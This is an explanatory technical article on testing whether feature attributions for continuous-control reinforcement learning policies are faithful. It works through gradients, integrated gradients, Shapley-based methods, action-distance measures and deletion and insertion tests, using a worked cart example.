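# Testing whether explanations of continuous-control agents are faithful: deletion, insertion and perturbation tests

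## What is being tested: policies, state features and attributions

Deletion, insertion and perturbation tests check an explanation of a machine-learning model against the model itself. The explanation ranks the model's inputs by importance. The tester changes inputs and measures whether the output changes as the ranking implies. Much of the method comes from work on image and text classifiers. Continuous-control agents turn measurements such as joint angles and velocities into numerical commands such as motor torques. Explanations of these agents also need testing, because engineers already cite feature rankings as reasons to trust a learned controller.

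### The control loop

At each step, a continuous-control agent receives the current state, a list of numbers describing the situation. Its policy, a function that is usually a neural network, turns that list into an action. The environment, which may be a simulator or a real machine, carries out the action, moves to a new state and issues a reward, a number that scores the step. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to maximize the expected return. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes a state as a set of features, each with its own range of values. A state feature is one number in the policy's input or a named group of them, such as the three components of a velocity.

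In continuous control, both the state and the action are lists of real numbers. An engineer could limit each command to a few levels, but the number of possible actions grows exponentially with the number of commands. Six joint torques at ten levels each give a million combinations. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) gives this growth as a reason to learn real-valued actions directly. The policy is a function $\pi$ from $\mathbb{R}^n$ to $\mathbb{R}^m$, where $n$ is the number of state values and $m$ is the number of commands. The return is $G = \sum_t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Training often uses a discounted version of this sum, in which later rewards count for less.

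Most of the test problems researchers use are small. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) use nine of them in *ORCAID*, a method for turning policies into readable rules. Mountain Car has two inputs, position and velocity, and one output, an acceleration. Half Cheetah, a simulated running body, has 17 inputs and six outputs.

Industrial cases can be just as compact. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to run a tool factory's air compressors. The state consists of the tank pressure, a short forecast of air demand and the current load of each compressor, and the action is a setpoint for each compressor. The reward penalizes energy cost, excess pressure and excessive switching on and off. On a representative day of recorded factory demand, the agent used about 4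 percent less energy than the installed controller.

### A cart that must return to zero

A much simpler policy will serve as the example throughout. A cart stands on a straight track and must return to the zero mark. Its state has four features: the position error p, which is the distance from the mark, positive to the right; the reading q of a second position sensor, which always equals p; the velocity v; and the motor temperature c, which has nothing to do with the task. The policy is

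$$a = -(2p + 0.5v)$$

where a is the acceleration. The position term pushes the cart back towards the mark and the velocity term acts as a brake. At p = q = 0.4 and v = 0.6 the cart is to the right of the mark and still moving away, so both terms push left, and the action is −(0.8 + 0.3) = −1.1.

The policy takes all four numbers as input, but its formula uses only p and v. We couldn't read this directly from a neural network, but we can from the cart's formula, so we can say exactly where an explanation, or a test of one, goes wrong.

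### Where attributions come from

An attribution gives each state feature a score for its influence on the policy's output. If the policy has several outputs, the analyst has to choose what to explain. In one analysis, Bezold and colleagues explained the sum of all compressor setpoints.

Gradients are the easiest scores to compute. A feature's gradient is the rate at which the action changes when only that feature changes slightly, and software for training neural networks computes it automatically. For the cart, the gradients are −2 for p, −0.5 for v and zero for q and c in every state. Bezold and colleagues averaged the absolute gradient for each input over 800 randomly generated states. Gradients depend on units, so measuring the cart's position in centimetres instead of metres would make the score of p a hundred times smaller and rank p below v. The usual remedy is to normalise the inputs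 first. Gradients are also zero wherever the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x accounts for the whole rise from the starting point. The same problem occurs in control policies whenever a command is at the motor's limit.

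Integrated gradients, the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, add up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline state x′ to the actual state x. For an output F and feature i,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, and 20 to 300 gradient computations are usually enough. With a baseline of all zeros, the cart's action of −1.1 splits into −0.8 for p and −0.3 for v. Integrated gradients can rank features differently from plain gradients because they measure how much of the current action, relative to the baseline, comes from each feature, while plain gradients measure how sensitive the action is to each feature. When the cart is close to the mark but moving fast, at p = 0.05 and v = 0.6, p still has the larger gradient, but its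 integrated gradient is only −0.1, compared with −0.3 for v.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players. Bring them in one at a time in random order, note how much the output changes when feature i arrives, and average over all orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(\mathrm{val}(S\cup\{i\}) - \mathrm{val}(S)\bigr).$$

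N is the set of all d features, and val(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. Computing the sum exactly requires the output for all $2^d$ subsets, which is impractical for images but often feasible in control, where the cart has 16 subsets and Half Cheetah has 131,072. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley methods, which includes approximations for larger inputs.

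Most networks cannot accept a missing input, so "present" needs a definition. Lundberg and Lee define val(S) as the average output given the values of the features in S. Because that average is hard to estimate, they offer a simplification that treats features as independent. Under this simplification, each feature's score in a linear policy is its weight times its deviation from its average. For the cart, treating p and q as independent gives q no credit. If absent features instead take the values that the present ones imply, p can be inferred from q alone, and the two sensors share the credit equally.

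Occlusion, the most direct method, replaces one feature with a reference value, such as zero or the feature's average, and records the change in the output. This is nearly a deletion test with a single feature, so the two can share flaws.

The table gives the scores at p = q = 0.4 and v = 0.6, assuming that every feature has a mean of zero and that v and c are independent of the position and of each other.

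| Method | p | q | v | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | −0.8 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Occlusion, reference value zero | −0.8 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Shapley, features treated as independent | −0.8 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Shapley, absent features inferred from present ones | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0 |

The last row is arithmetically correct. It shows how much an observer can infer about the action from each reading, and q is very informative. But the policy does not use q, so someone who wants to know which sensor cable must not fail would draw the wrong conclusion. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes assumptions of this sort, and that authors should report them along with the scores.

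Bezold and colleagues found such a disagreement in the factory set-up with three compressors and three forecast steps. Gradients ranked the first forecast value above every compressor load, while SHAP ranked the load of one compressor above that forecast. Both methods ranked pressure first.

Other explanations rank the time steps of an episode, rather than features, by how much the choice of action mattered at each one. Saulières separates explanations of a single action from explanations of a sequence or of a whole policy. Rankings of time steps need separate tests, and we consider only rankings of features here.

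### Faithfulness and the things people mistake for it

Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the policy depends on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a flawed classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap highlighting that background instead of the tumour would look absurd but would be correct about the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about the reverse case, such as a judge who reads a convincing but wrong explanation of a reoffending prediction and takes it for the model's actual grounds.

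Judging attributions by their plausibility is especially tempting in control, because the features have names and engineers have views on which should matter. Bezold and colleagues observe that the high rank of pressure fits the physics of compressed air, and they count this in the policy's favour. That is reasonable if the attribution is faithful, but the fit with physics cannot establish that it is. They also ran SHAP on an agent after only five training iterations, and the load of one compressor ranked highest. They suggest that this ranking may reflect noise or the network's random starting weights. That may be so, but a barely trained network may really depend most on that input, in which case the odd ranking is faithful.

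The same authors also use the phrase "input perturbation testing" for a different test. They hold the pressure fixed, sweep the demand forecast from idle to overload and check that the compressors respond sensibly. This tests the policy but not the attribution.

Stability, meaning that similar inputs receive similar explanations, is also a separate property. Lago and colleagues call it consistency and want it checked before anything else. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, uses "consistency" only for getting the same explanation on repeated runs, and "continuity" for getting similar explanations for similar inputs. An attribution that returned the same scores for every state would pass either check but be worthless. A faithful attribution also doesn't have to be smooth. The compressor policy jumps at the demand levels where it switches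 on another machine, and an accurate explanation may well jump there too, so a strict stability check at the start could reject good explanations.

"Fidelity" is the most confusing of these terms because it has two meanings. Dembinsky and colleagues and Lago and colleagues use it to mean faithfulness. In work on surrogates, which are simple models that imitate a complicated one, it means how closely the surrogate's outputs match the original's. ORCAID, for example, builds surrogates for policies with continuous actions. It splits the state space with a decision tree whose branches test weighted sums of features, fits a linear formula for the action in each region, and merges similar regions into a few rules. Two rules suffice for Mountain Car. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measure fidelity as the mean squared difference between the surrogate's actions and the policy's.

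A surrogate can score perfectly on this measure and still be wrong about what the policy depends on. For example, the formula a = −(2q + 0.5v) reproduces the cart's action exactly in every state the cart visits, because q always equals p, but it uses the wrong sensor. Only inputs in which p and q differ can reveal the mistake. ORCAID adds random noise to the states at which it queries the policy, which would separate the two sensors, but it also means querying the policy on readings that contradict each other.

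Testing requires a more exact definition of faithfulness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives one that also applies to control. For a given model, family of interventions and tolerance, an attribution is faithful if its scores predict the effects of those interventions to within that tolerance. The paper also requires that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. Ordinary policies often fail this condition because they were not trained with sensors missing. The definition also makes faithfulness a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg had urged, arguing that any explanation simpler than the model loses something and will be wrong somewhere.

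### Why there is no answer key

People cannot grade an attribution by comparing it with the correct one, because they don't know the correct one. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to judge an explanation, they would not need it. Expert labels record what a model ought to depend on, so comparing an attribution with them tests its plausibility.

Anyone with a policy's weights can run it on any input, but knowing the function does not determine how to compress it into one number per feature. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a fully known function, the product $x_1x_2$, at the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients assign one half to each input from a baseline of (0, 0), but assign everything to $x_2$ from a baseline of (1, 0). Both attributions are correct for their baselines.

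Researchers therefore test attributions by changing the input. If an attribution is faithful, replacing a feature it ranks highly should change the output more than replacing one it ranks low, and researchers can check this without knowing the correct scores. Deletion and insertion tests extend the idea to whole rankings. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the evaluation methods of 362 publications into 41 groups. The second-largest group, with 75 references, contains tests that change inputs in the order an attribution ranks them. The largest, with 119, compares explanations with annotated or artificially constructed answers, and the reviewers warn that comparisons with human annotations tend to measure plausibility.

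Sundararajan and colleagues saw early that when an intervention changes the output in an unexpected way, the cause may be a bad attribution, a badly behaved model or the strangeness of the altered input. They found no empirical test that could tell these apart, so they turned to axioms, properties such as completeness that a method provably has. Axioms are useful, but they do not remove the need to test. Both sets of scores for $x_1x_2$ satisfy completeness, and the proof does not establish which baseline suits the user's question.

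### How control differs from image classification

An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and no single pixel is of much interest on its own. The compressor agent with three forecast steps has only seven inputs, each with a name and a unit. With so few features, the test curve is coarse, and swapping two ranks can change it a great deal. A random ordering is also more likely to be right. For the cart's four features, the chance is one in 12, because the policy uses neither q nor c and those two can be ranked in either order.

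The features also depend on one another, through physics as well as through duplicate sensors. Velocity is the rate of change of position, and the angles of the hip, knee and ankle together determine where the foot is. Dembinsky and colleagues caution that removing a feature may leave the output unchanged when a redundant one remains, so a feature that matters can appear unimportant. The opposite problem arises when the tester replaces one of two dependent features but leaves the other, because the policy then receives an off-distribution input, a pair of readings that never occurred in training.

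A control policy's output also differs from an image classifier's. A classifier reports a probability between 0 and 1 for its chosen class, and removing the evidence for that class should lower it. An acceleration can be positive or negative and has no such scale, so removing a relevant feature can strengthen the action. For example, if the cart is at p = 0.4 and already moving back at v = −0.6, the action is −0.5, and setting the velocity to zero changes it to −0.8, a stronger push. An action of zero isn't neutral either, because it is itself a command to coast. If the policy outputs six torques, the test also needs a way to combine six changes into one.

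Finally, every action of a controller alters the next state, unlike a classifier's answer, which does not affect the next image, so small differences can grow. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues found that surrogates with a lower action error did not always earn a higher return, because slight deviations compounded into different trajectories. They suspect that the same sensitivity explains the poor results of some surrogates on a double-pendulum balancing task. Feedback can also hide a difference. If the cart pushes too weakly at one step, it ends up farther from the mark than it should be, which makes p larger at the next step and the next push stronger.

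## Deciding what to measure: the action, the predicted value or the return

"This feature matters" can mean that removing the feature changes the action, an estimate of future reward, or the return the agent earns. A test has to measure whichever of these the explanation is about, because a feature can affect one without affecting the others.

The cart shows how far they can come apart. Many agents have a second network besides the policy, the critic, which estimates the return to expect from a given state. The training algorithm uses these estimates to improve the policy, but nothing makes the two networks depend on the same inputs. Suppose the cart's critic happens to take the position from the second sensor:

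$$\hat V = -(4q^2 + v^2).$$

At p = q = 0.4 and v = 0.6, the estimate is −1. Setting p to zero changes the action from −1.1 to −0.3 but does not change the estimate. If p stays at zero from then on, only the brake still works, and the cart rolls to a stop 1.6 to the right of the mark. Setting q to zero does not affect the action or where the cart stops, but it raises the estimate from −1 to −0.36, because the critic then computes the estimate as if the cart were at the mark. A tester who measured the estimate would rank q first and p equal with the motor temperature.

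### Behaviour, predictions and outcomes

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, call the three targets behaviour, predictions and outcomes. Their framework, SVERL, keeps the Shapley formula and changes only val(S), the output when the agent knows just the features in S. Game theorists call val the characteristic function. For a state s, the behaviour version is

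$$\mathrm{val}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu(s') \mid s'_S = s_S\bigr],$$

where μ is the policy's mean action and s′ is a state drawn from those the agent visits that share the known values. It is the average action over all the situations the agent could be in, given what it knows. The prediction version averages the estimated return in the same way:

$$\mathrm{val}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat V(s') \mid s'_S = s_S\bigr].$$

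The outcome version is an actual return. The agent acts on its partial knowledge whenever it is in state s and follows its normal policy everywhere else:

$$\mathrm{val}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[G \mid \text{start in } s,\ \text{know only } S \text{ while in } s\bigr].$$

If the agent chooses from a short list of actions, the probability of one action replaces μ. Averaging over matching states is one way to fill in hidden features, and a later section compares the alternatives.

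One of their examples can be checked by hand. A vehicle follows road signs that show a direction and a distance. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows 10 miles, but the routes to the left and right are equally long. At the second, the sign points left and shows 2 miles, and a wrong turn leads off the map and ends the episode. Each move gives a reward of -1 and reaching the goal gives 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. The vehicle can identify the junction from either feature alone, so the two features always share the credit equally.

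| Junction | Target | Nothing known | Either or both features known | Score of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
| First | Return | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| First | Predicted return | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 |
| Second | Probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Second | Return | 4 | 9 | +2.5 |
| Second | Predicted return | 8.5 | 9 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign determines which way the agent turns but adds nothing to the return. It also lowers the predicted value, because it shows that the goal is still far away. A tester who checked the behaviour scores by hiding the sign and measuring the return would find no change, and might reject a correct explanation.

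The targets also diverge in cases without two equally good routes. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023), an agent crosses a small grid, and in one square its x-coordinate contributes more than its y-coordinate to choosing the best move. Both contribute equally to the return, because knowing x also makes the worst move more likely. Knowing a feature can even lower the return. In a similar grid from the 2025 paper, the expected return from one square is 6.83 if the agent knows neither coordinate, 6.5 if it knows only y, and 7 if it knows only x or both. The outcome score of y is therefore about −0.17. Hiding a feature with a negative outcome score can raise the return, and a tester who expects every removal to lower it would misread that result.

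Prediction scores can also miss features that affect the outcome. A perfect noughts-and-crosses player facing a perfect opponent always draws, so the predicted return, and therefore every prediction score, is zero in every position. Yet the player uses the opponent's two marks in a row to decide where to block, and those marks receive the highest outcome scores. Beechey and colleagues point out that several earlier applications ran SHAP on the value function. Those explanations describe predictions and should not be read as explanations of the agent's behaviour or performance.

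Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) note in *BXRL* that outcome scores can also miss a feature that strongly affects how the environment moves, giving it a zero if the agent's best decisions do not depend on it. For example, the weight of a robot's load might affect every movement but score zero if the same commands are best for any load.

### One state or all of them

The outcome version above is local because it hides features in a single state. The 2023 paper also has a global version, which hides them in every state and averages the scores over the states the agent visits. In one grid, the global scores were 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y.

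The two versions differ more for a continuous-control agent than for one on a grid. A grid agent that bumps into a wall stays in the same square and can repeat its mistake many times. A cart almost never returns to exactly the same position and velocity, so the local version amounts to one altered action. If the cart acts fifty times a second, hiding p for one step causes a velocity error of 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016, and the next steps correct most of it. A small local score is therefore poor evidence that the agent could do without the feature. Only the global version can test a claim about a sensor that fails permanently.

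Beechey and colleagues prove that if states are weighted by how often the agent visits them, each feature's behaviour scores average to exactly zero, and so do its prediction scores. These scores are deviations from an average, so the positive ones cancel the negative ones, which does not generally happen with outcome scores. Taking absolute values before averaging, as Bezold and colleagues did with their gradients, prevents the cancellation and allows a single ranking for the whole policy.

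### Approximating the scores

Computing exact SVERL scores requires evaluating every subset of features and averaging over all states, so the examples so far come from grids and puzzles. The 2025 paper defines the version for continuous actions but gives no worked example.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, introduce FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to estimate the scores. For behaviour scores, the first network receives a state with each hidden feature replaced by a placeholder outside the normal range, and learns to match the policy's output for the full state. Many states look alike once some features are hidden, so the network cannot match every output exactly. The squared-error loss instead moves its output towards the policy's average output over those states, which is the val(S) of the behaviour version. A second network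 then learns to output the Shapley scores directly. Outcome scores need one more network, which uses reinforcement learning to predict the expected return for each combination of state and hidden features.

Accuracy could be checked only in small problems. In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, the mean squared error against the exact values fell below 0.01 for the behaviour and outcome versions of val(S) and for the outcome scores. An error close to that limit, equivalent to a root-mean-square error of 0.1, could still swap two features in a ranking, since the behaviour scores in the road-sign example were only 0.25. Errors also accumulated, so a network trained on another network's estimates was less accurate than one trained on exact values.

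In larger versions of the game, with 24 to 36 features, the first behaviour network needed 1.1 to 1.3 million training updates and the second 0.7 to 0.8 million. The number did not grow with the size of the game, and everything ran on one workstation with a single graphics card. Nobody can compute the exact scores at that size, so the second network's low training loss shows only that it reproduces the first network's estimates, which may be wrong. Beechey and Şimşek also found that replacing the first network with one randomly drawn matching state per update halved the total training time for behaviour scores. It saved little for outcomes, because reinforcement learning takes most of the time there.

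All these tests used discrete states and actions. The shortcut looks up stored states whose known values match exactly, but two real-valued velocities almost never do, so a continuous-control agent would need a model of which states are likely. The network with placeholders does not need exact matches and should transfer more easily, although its accuracy on continuous control is unknown. For a controller with a dozen inputs, computing the averages over states is harder than dealing with the number of subsets.

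### Putting a number on a changed action

To test a claim about an agent's behaviour, the tester compares the action before and after altering the input. An action with one command gives a single difference, but an action that controls seven joints gives seven, Δ₁ to Δ₇, and how the tester combines them can affect which feature ranks first.

The simplest choice is to report the absolute change |Δⱼ| for each joint separately. This suits an attribution that explains one joint's command, and it shows when a feature matters to the elbow but not to the wrist. However, each joint then has its own ranking.

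Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squares, gives one number, but only after scaling does it mean much. Take a robot arm whose shoulder torque runs from −100 to 100 newton metres and whose wrist torque runs from −2 to 2. Removing feature A changes the shoulder torque by 5, and removing feature B changes the wrist torque by 1. Without scaling, A has five times the effect of B. If the tester divides each change by the joint's maximum torque,

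$$d = \sqrt{\sum_j (\Delta_j / r_j)^2},$$

A scores 0.05 and B scores 0.5, so B now has ten times the effect of A. Some testers may instead divide by each command's standard deviation over recorded states. That works if every joint moves a good deal, but if the policy holds one joint almost still, the standard deviation of that joint's command is tiny, and trivial changes in its torque dominate the total.

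Many policies output a probability distribution during training, usually a Gaussian with a mean and a spread σ for each command, so that the agent explores. The natural comparison between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over actions drawn from the first, of the logarithm of how much more probable the first makes them than the second does. Rachum and colleagues mention its common use in training, where it keeps each update from changing the policy too drastically. For two Gaussians with the same spread it is

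$$D = \sum_j \frac{\Delta_j^2}{2\sigma_j^2}.$$

A shift of 0.3 in the mean of one command gives D = 0.09/0.02 = 4.5 if σ = 0.1, and D = 0.09/0.5 = 0.18 if σ = 0.5. The divergence is 25 times larger in the first case, although the mean moves by the same amount. The spread often shrinks during training, so a feature can appear to become more important even if its effect on the mean has not changed. For the same reason, divergences from policies with different spreads cannot be used to compare how far the command moved. If the deployed robot carries out the mean action, σ does not affect what it does.

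Some policies also compute the spread σ from the state, so altering the input can change σ without changing the mean. The divergence is then about 1.1 if σ goes from 0.1 to 0.5, and about 10.4 if it goes from 0.5 to 0.1. Its size depends on which distribution comes first, so a report should give the direction of the comparison as well as the spreads.

### Commands at their limits

Many policies apply tanh, an S-shaped function, to their output to keep each command between −1 and 1. Because tanh is nearly flat at both ends, the change in the command also depends on where the input to tanh started. If removing a feature lowers that input from 3 to 2, the command falls from 0.995 to 0.964, a change of only 0.03. A one-unit drop from 0.5 to −0.5 changes the command by 0.92, about thirty times as much.

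The tester has to decide whether to measure the action before or after the tanh squashes it. The motor receives the squashed value, so a claim about what the robot does calls for the change after squashing. But a feature can help hold the command near its limit even if removing it changes the squashed value only slightly. Suppose the value before squashing is 3 because two features contribute 2 each and everything else contributes −1. Removing either feature leaves 1, and the command falls from 0.995 to 0.76. Removing both leaves −1, and the command reverses to −0.76. Each feature looks minor while the other is present, so the effect of removing one in a deletion test depends on whether the other has already been removed.

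The Gaussian divergence overstates the change in the command here, because squashing two distributions with the same one-to-one function leaves the divergence between them unchanged. With σ = 0.1, the fall in the pre-squashing mean from 3 to 2 gives a divergence of 50, while the command at the mean moves by only 0.03.

### Counting what the change costs

None of these distances distinguishes a harmful change from a harmless one. The critic offers a way to do so. Many critics take an action as well as a state and estimate Q(s, a), the return to expect if the agent takes action a now and follows its usual policy afterwards. If s̃ is the altered input, the drop in value is

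$$Q(s, \pi(s)) - Q(s, \pi(\tilde s)).$$

Suppose that near the best action the critic's value falls by 5Δ₁² + 0.05Δ₂², where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the commands to two joints. The first coefficient is larger because the first joint carries the load, while the second only turns the gripper. If perturbing one feature changes the first command by 0.1, the value falls by 0.05. If perturbing another feature changes the second command by 0.5, the value falls by 0.0125. The second feature therefore scores five times as high as the first when measured by plain distance between actions, but only a quarter as high when measured by the drop in the critic's value.

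Both terms must use the true state s. If the critic also receives s̃, the drop mixes the effect on the action with the effect on the critic's prediction. With the cart's critic, for example, hiding a sensor raised the predicted value. When both terms use s, the drop approximates the local outcome measure with little computation, because it estimates how much one altered action would reduce the return. The estimate is only as accurate as the critic, which may be badly wrong about actions the agent rarely tried. The drop can also be negative, either because the critic is wrong or because the policy's original action was not the best one.

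Sometimes the claim is about a pattern of actions. Rachum and colleagues allow any number computed from the policy to be explained, such as a robot's jerkiness, which they measure as the average squared change in the mean action between consecutive observations. The features that make the robot jerky may differ from those that determine its torques, so the same attribution may not explain both. They propose adapting SVERL to such measures but have not implemented this adaptation.

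### Weighting joints by their effect on the hand

In *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations*, Kim and Choi (2023) chose a different target, the movement of a robot arm's hand. Their policies turned a camera image and joint readings into motor torques for three simulated tasks (reaching, inserting a peg and opening a door) and for reaching with a real Baxter robot. The same torque moves the hand by different amounts depending on the joint, so they applied each joint's torque separately, calculated how far the hand would move per unit of torque, and used the result as that joint's weight. An input's score is the weighted sum of its scores for the individual torques.

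These weights relate the explanation to something an engineer cares about, but they are distances without direction. If hiding an input makes one joint move the hand 2 centimetres to the left and another move it 2 centimetres to the right, the weighted sum counts both movements even though the hand stays where it is. A safer way to test a claim about the hand is to calculate where it goes under the full original command and under the full altered command.

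Kim and Choi also had to modify the attribution method. Relevance propagation starts with the output and passes it back through the network layer by layer, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution. The rule they used comes from Deep Taylor Decomposition, which approximates each layer by a linear function around a nearby point where the layer's output is zero. The derivation assumes positive inputs and outputs. Image classifiers can meet this condition, since pixel values and class scores can all be positive, but joint positions, velocities and torques can be positive or negative. With negative values, the required zero point may not exist. Relevance can also cancel. For example, a neuron that receives +3 from one torque and −3 from another ends up with zero, although it drives both. Kim and Choi therefore flipped the sign of each negative input or output together with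 the weights attached to it. This preserves the magnitudes but no longer shows whether an input pushed a torque up or down.

With these changes, the image received about 20 percent of the relevance in simulated reaching, 60 percent in peg insertion, 30 percent in door opening and 35 percent on the real robot. Joint and hand positions ranked high throughout, and velocities ranked lowest.

### Why agreement between methods is weak evidence

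Kim and Choi state that relevance has no ground truth, and they ran three attribution methods to verify their results: Deep Taylor Decomposition, Relative Attributing Propagation and Guided Backpropagation. They found the same overall tendencies in all three. To save space, their charts show all three only for door opening.

This agreement would be strong evidence if the methods made their errors independently, but all three work backwards from the output through the same weights. Deep Taylor Decomposition and Relative Attributing Propagation also both implicitly multiply a gradient by the input value. Guided Backpropagation does not, so Kim and Choi multiplied its scores by the input to make the comparison fair. That is a sensible way to put the methods on the same scale, but it makes them more alike, because an input whose value is zero now scores zero in all three, whatever the policy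 does with it.

Methods that share an assumption can agree and all be wrong. Suppose the cart's policy is a = −(tanh(10p) + 0.5v), again at p = 0.4 and v = 0.6. The tanh is almost flat at this point, so gradient times input gives position a magnitude of 0.005 and velocity 0.3. Yet setting p to zero changes the action by 1.0, while setting v to zero changes it by only 0.3. Other methods that rely on the local gradient would also rank velocity far ahead, so adding them would only make the wrong ranking look better supported.

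The comparison was also coarse, because it covered only the shares of a few groups of inputs, such as the image and the joint positions. Two methods can agree that positions matter most while disagreeing about which joint matters. Kim and Choi did carry out one intervention, moving the target partway through a run. The relevance of the position inputs fell, and that of the image and velocities rose. It is encouraging that the scores respond to events, but an unfaithful attribution could respond too. A direct check would blank the camera or freeze a joint reading and measure how much the hand's movement changes.

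Disagreement between methods is more informative than agreement, but it does not show which method is wrong. The methods may simply be measuring different things, as with the two Shapley versions and the cart's second sensor.

### Matching the measure to the claim

The claim should be a sentence about one quantity, the attribution should be computed for that quantity, and the test should measure it.

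| Claim about the feature | What to measure when it is removed |
|---|---|
| One joint's command depends on it | Absolute change in that command, after any squashing |
| The command as a whole depends on it | Euclidean distance, with each change divided by the joint's range |
| The movement of the hand depends on it | Distance between the hand's positions under the original and the altered command |
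| The distribution of exploratory actions depends on it | Gaussian divergence, reported with σ |
| This one decision would be worse without it | Drop in the critic's value, with the true state in both terms |
| The forecast of future reward depends on it | Change in the critic's estimate for the altered state |
| The agent needs it to do the task | Return over whole episodes, which means rerunning the agent without it |

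An engineer who wants to know which of the cart's sensor cables must not fail needs to measure the return. A large change in the action is a reason to suspect a cable, but feedback may correct for it. To explain why the cart braked hard at a particular moment, the engineer needs to measure the action instead of the return, since the cart might have reached the mark just as well without braking.

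## Running deletion and insertion tests on recorded states

Once the tester has matched the measure to the claim, the easiest check to run is a one-step test. The tester takes states recorded during normal operation, replaces their features in order of their attribution ranking, and compares the resulting actions. No robot has to move, because the test only needs the actions the policy computes.

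### Where the tests come from

Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier, were already common when Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, proposed a way to score them. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and overwrote the squares with random noise, the most relevant first. After each step they recorded the classifier's score f for the original class. A heatmap's quality was the average drop,

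$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Bigl\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Bigr\rangle,$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after k replacements, L is the number of replacements and the angle brackets denote an average over images. AOPC stands for the area over the perturbation curve. If the heatmap puts the squares that matter first, the score drops early and the AOPC is large. Samek and colleagues overwrote 100 squares, about 16 percent of each image, and averaged over 5,040 images per dataset. On one dataset, gradient-based heatmaps did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues put this down to images unlike those in the classifier's training set.

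*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) named the deletion test and added the insertion test. The deletion test removes pixels from most to least important and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. A lower area under the curve (AUC) is better. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the sharp pixels in the same order, so a higher AUC is better.

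### The procedure for a state vector

For a policy π, a recorded state s with n features and a vector r of reference values, the tests run as follows.

1. Compute the original action $a_0 = \pi(s)$. If the policy adds random noise for exploration, use its mean action. If it has a memory of earlier steps, restore the recorded memory before every evaluation.
2. Compute the attribution for this state and sort the features by it, with a rule for ties fixed in advance.
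3. Replace the top feature with its reference value, run the policy once and store the action. Leave that feature replaced, replace the next one, and continue until every feature has its reference value. This gives the actions $a_0, a_1, \dots, a_n$.
4. Turn each action into a distance $d_k$ from $a_0$, with a measure that suits the claim.
5. Plot $d_k$ against k/n and compute the area under the curve:

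$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{d_{k-1}+d_k}{2}.$$

6. For the insertion test, start from r, restore the recorded values in the same order, and again measure each action's distance from $a_0$.
7. Repeat for many states and average.

Each test evaluates the policy n + 1 times per state, where n is the number of inputs. Half Cheetah has 17 inputs and needs 18 evaluations per state, so testing a thousand states takes seconds.

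Results should state the unit of the distance. *PRISM* (2026), which removes learned features inside robot policies rather than their inputs, reports the change in a walking humanoid's joint targets as a Euclidean distance over all the joints, in radians. For a second policy, it reports the mean absolute change per command, in normalised units. If seven commands each change by 0.1, the Euclidean distance is 0.26 and the mean absolute change is 0.1, so readers cannot compare the two sets of results.

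### The cart's scores

At p = q = 0.4 and v = 0.6, the cart's action is −1.1. With zero as the reference value, deleting p changes the action by 0.8, and deleting v as well brings the change to 1.1. Deleting q and c does not change the action. The order p, v, q, c therefore gives changes of 0, 0.8, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.1. The area under this curve is 0.89, and dividing it by the final change of 1.1 gives a normalised area of 0.81.

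| Order of deletion | Change in the action after each step | Normalised area |
|---|---|---|
| p, v, q, c | 0, 0.8, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 | 0.81 |
| p, q, v, c | 0, 0.8, 0.8, 1.1, 1.1 | 0.74 |
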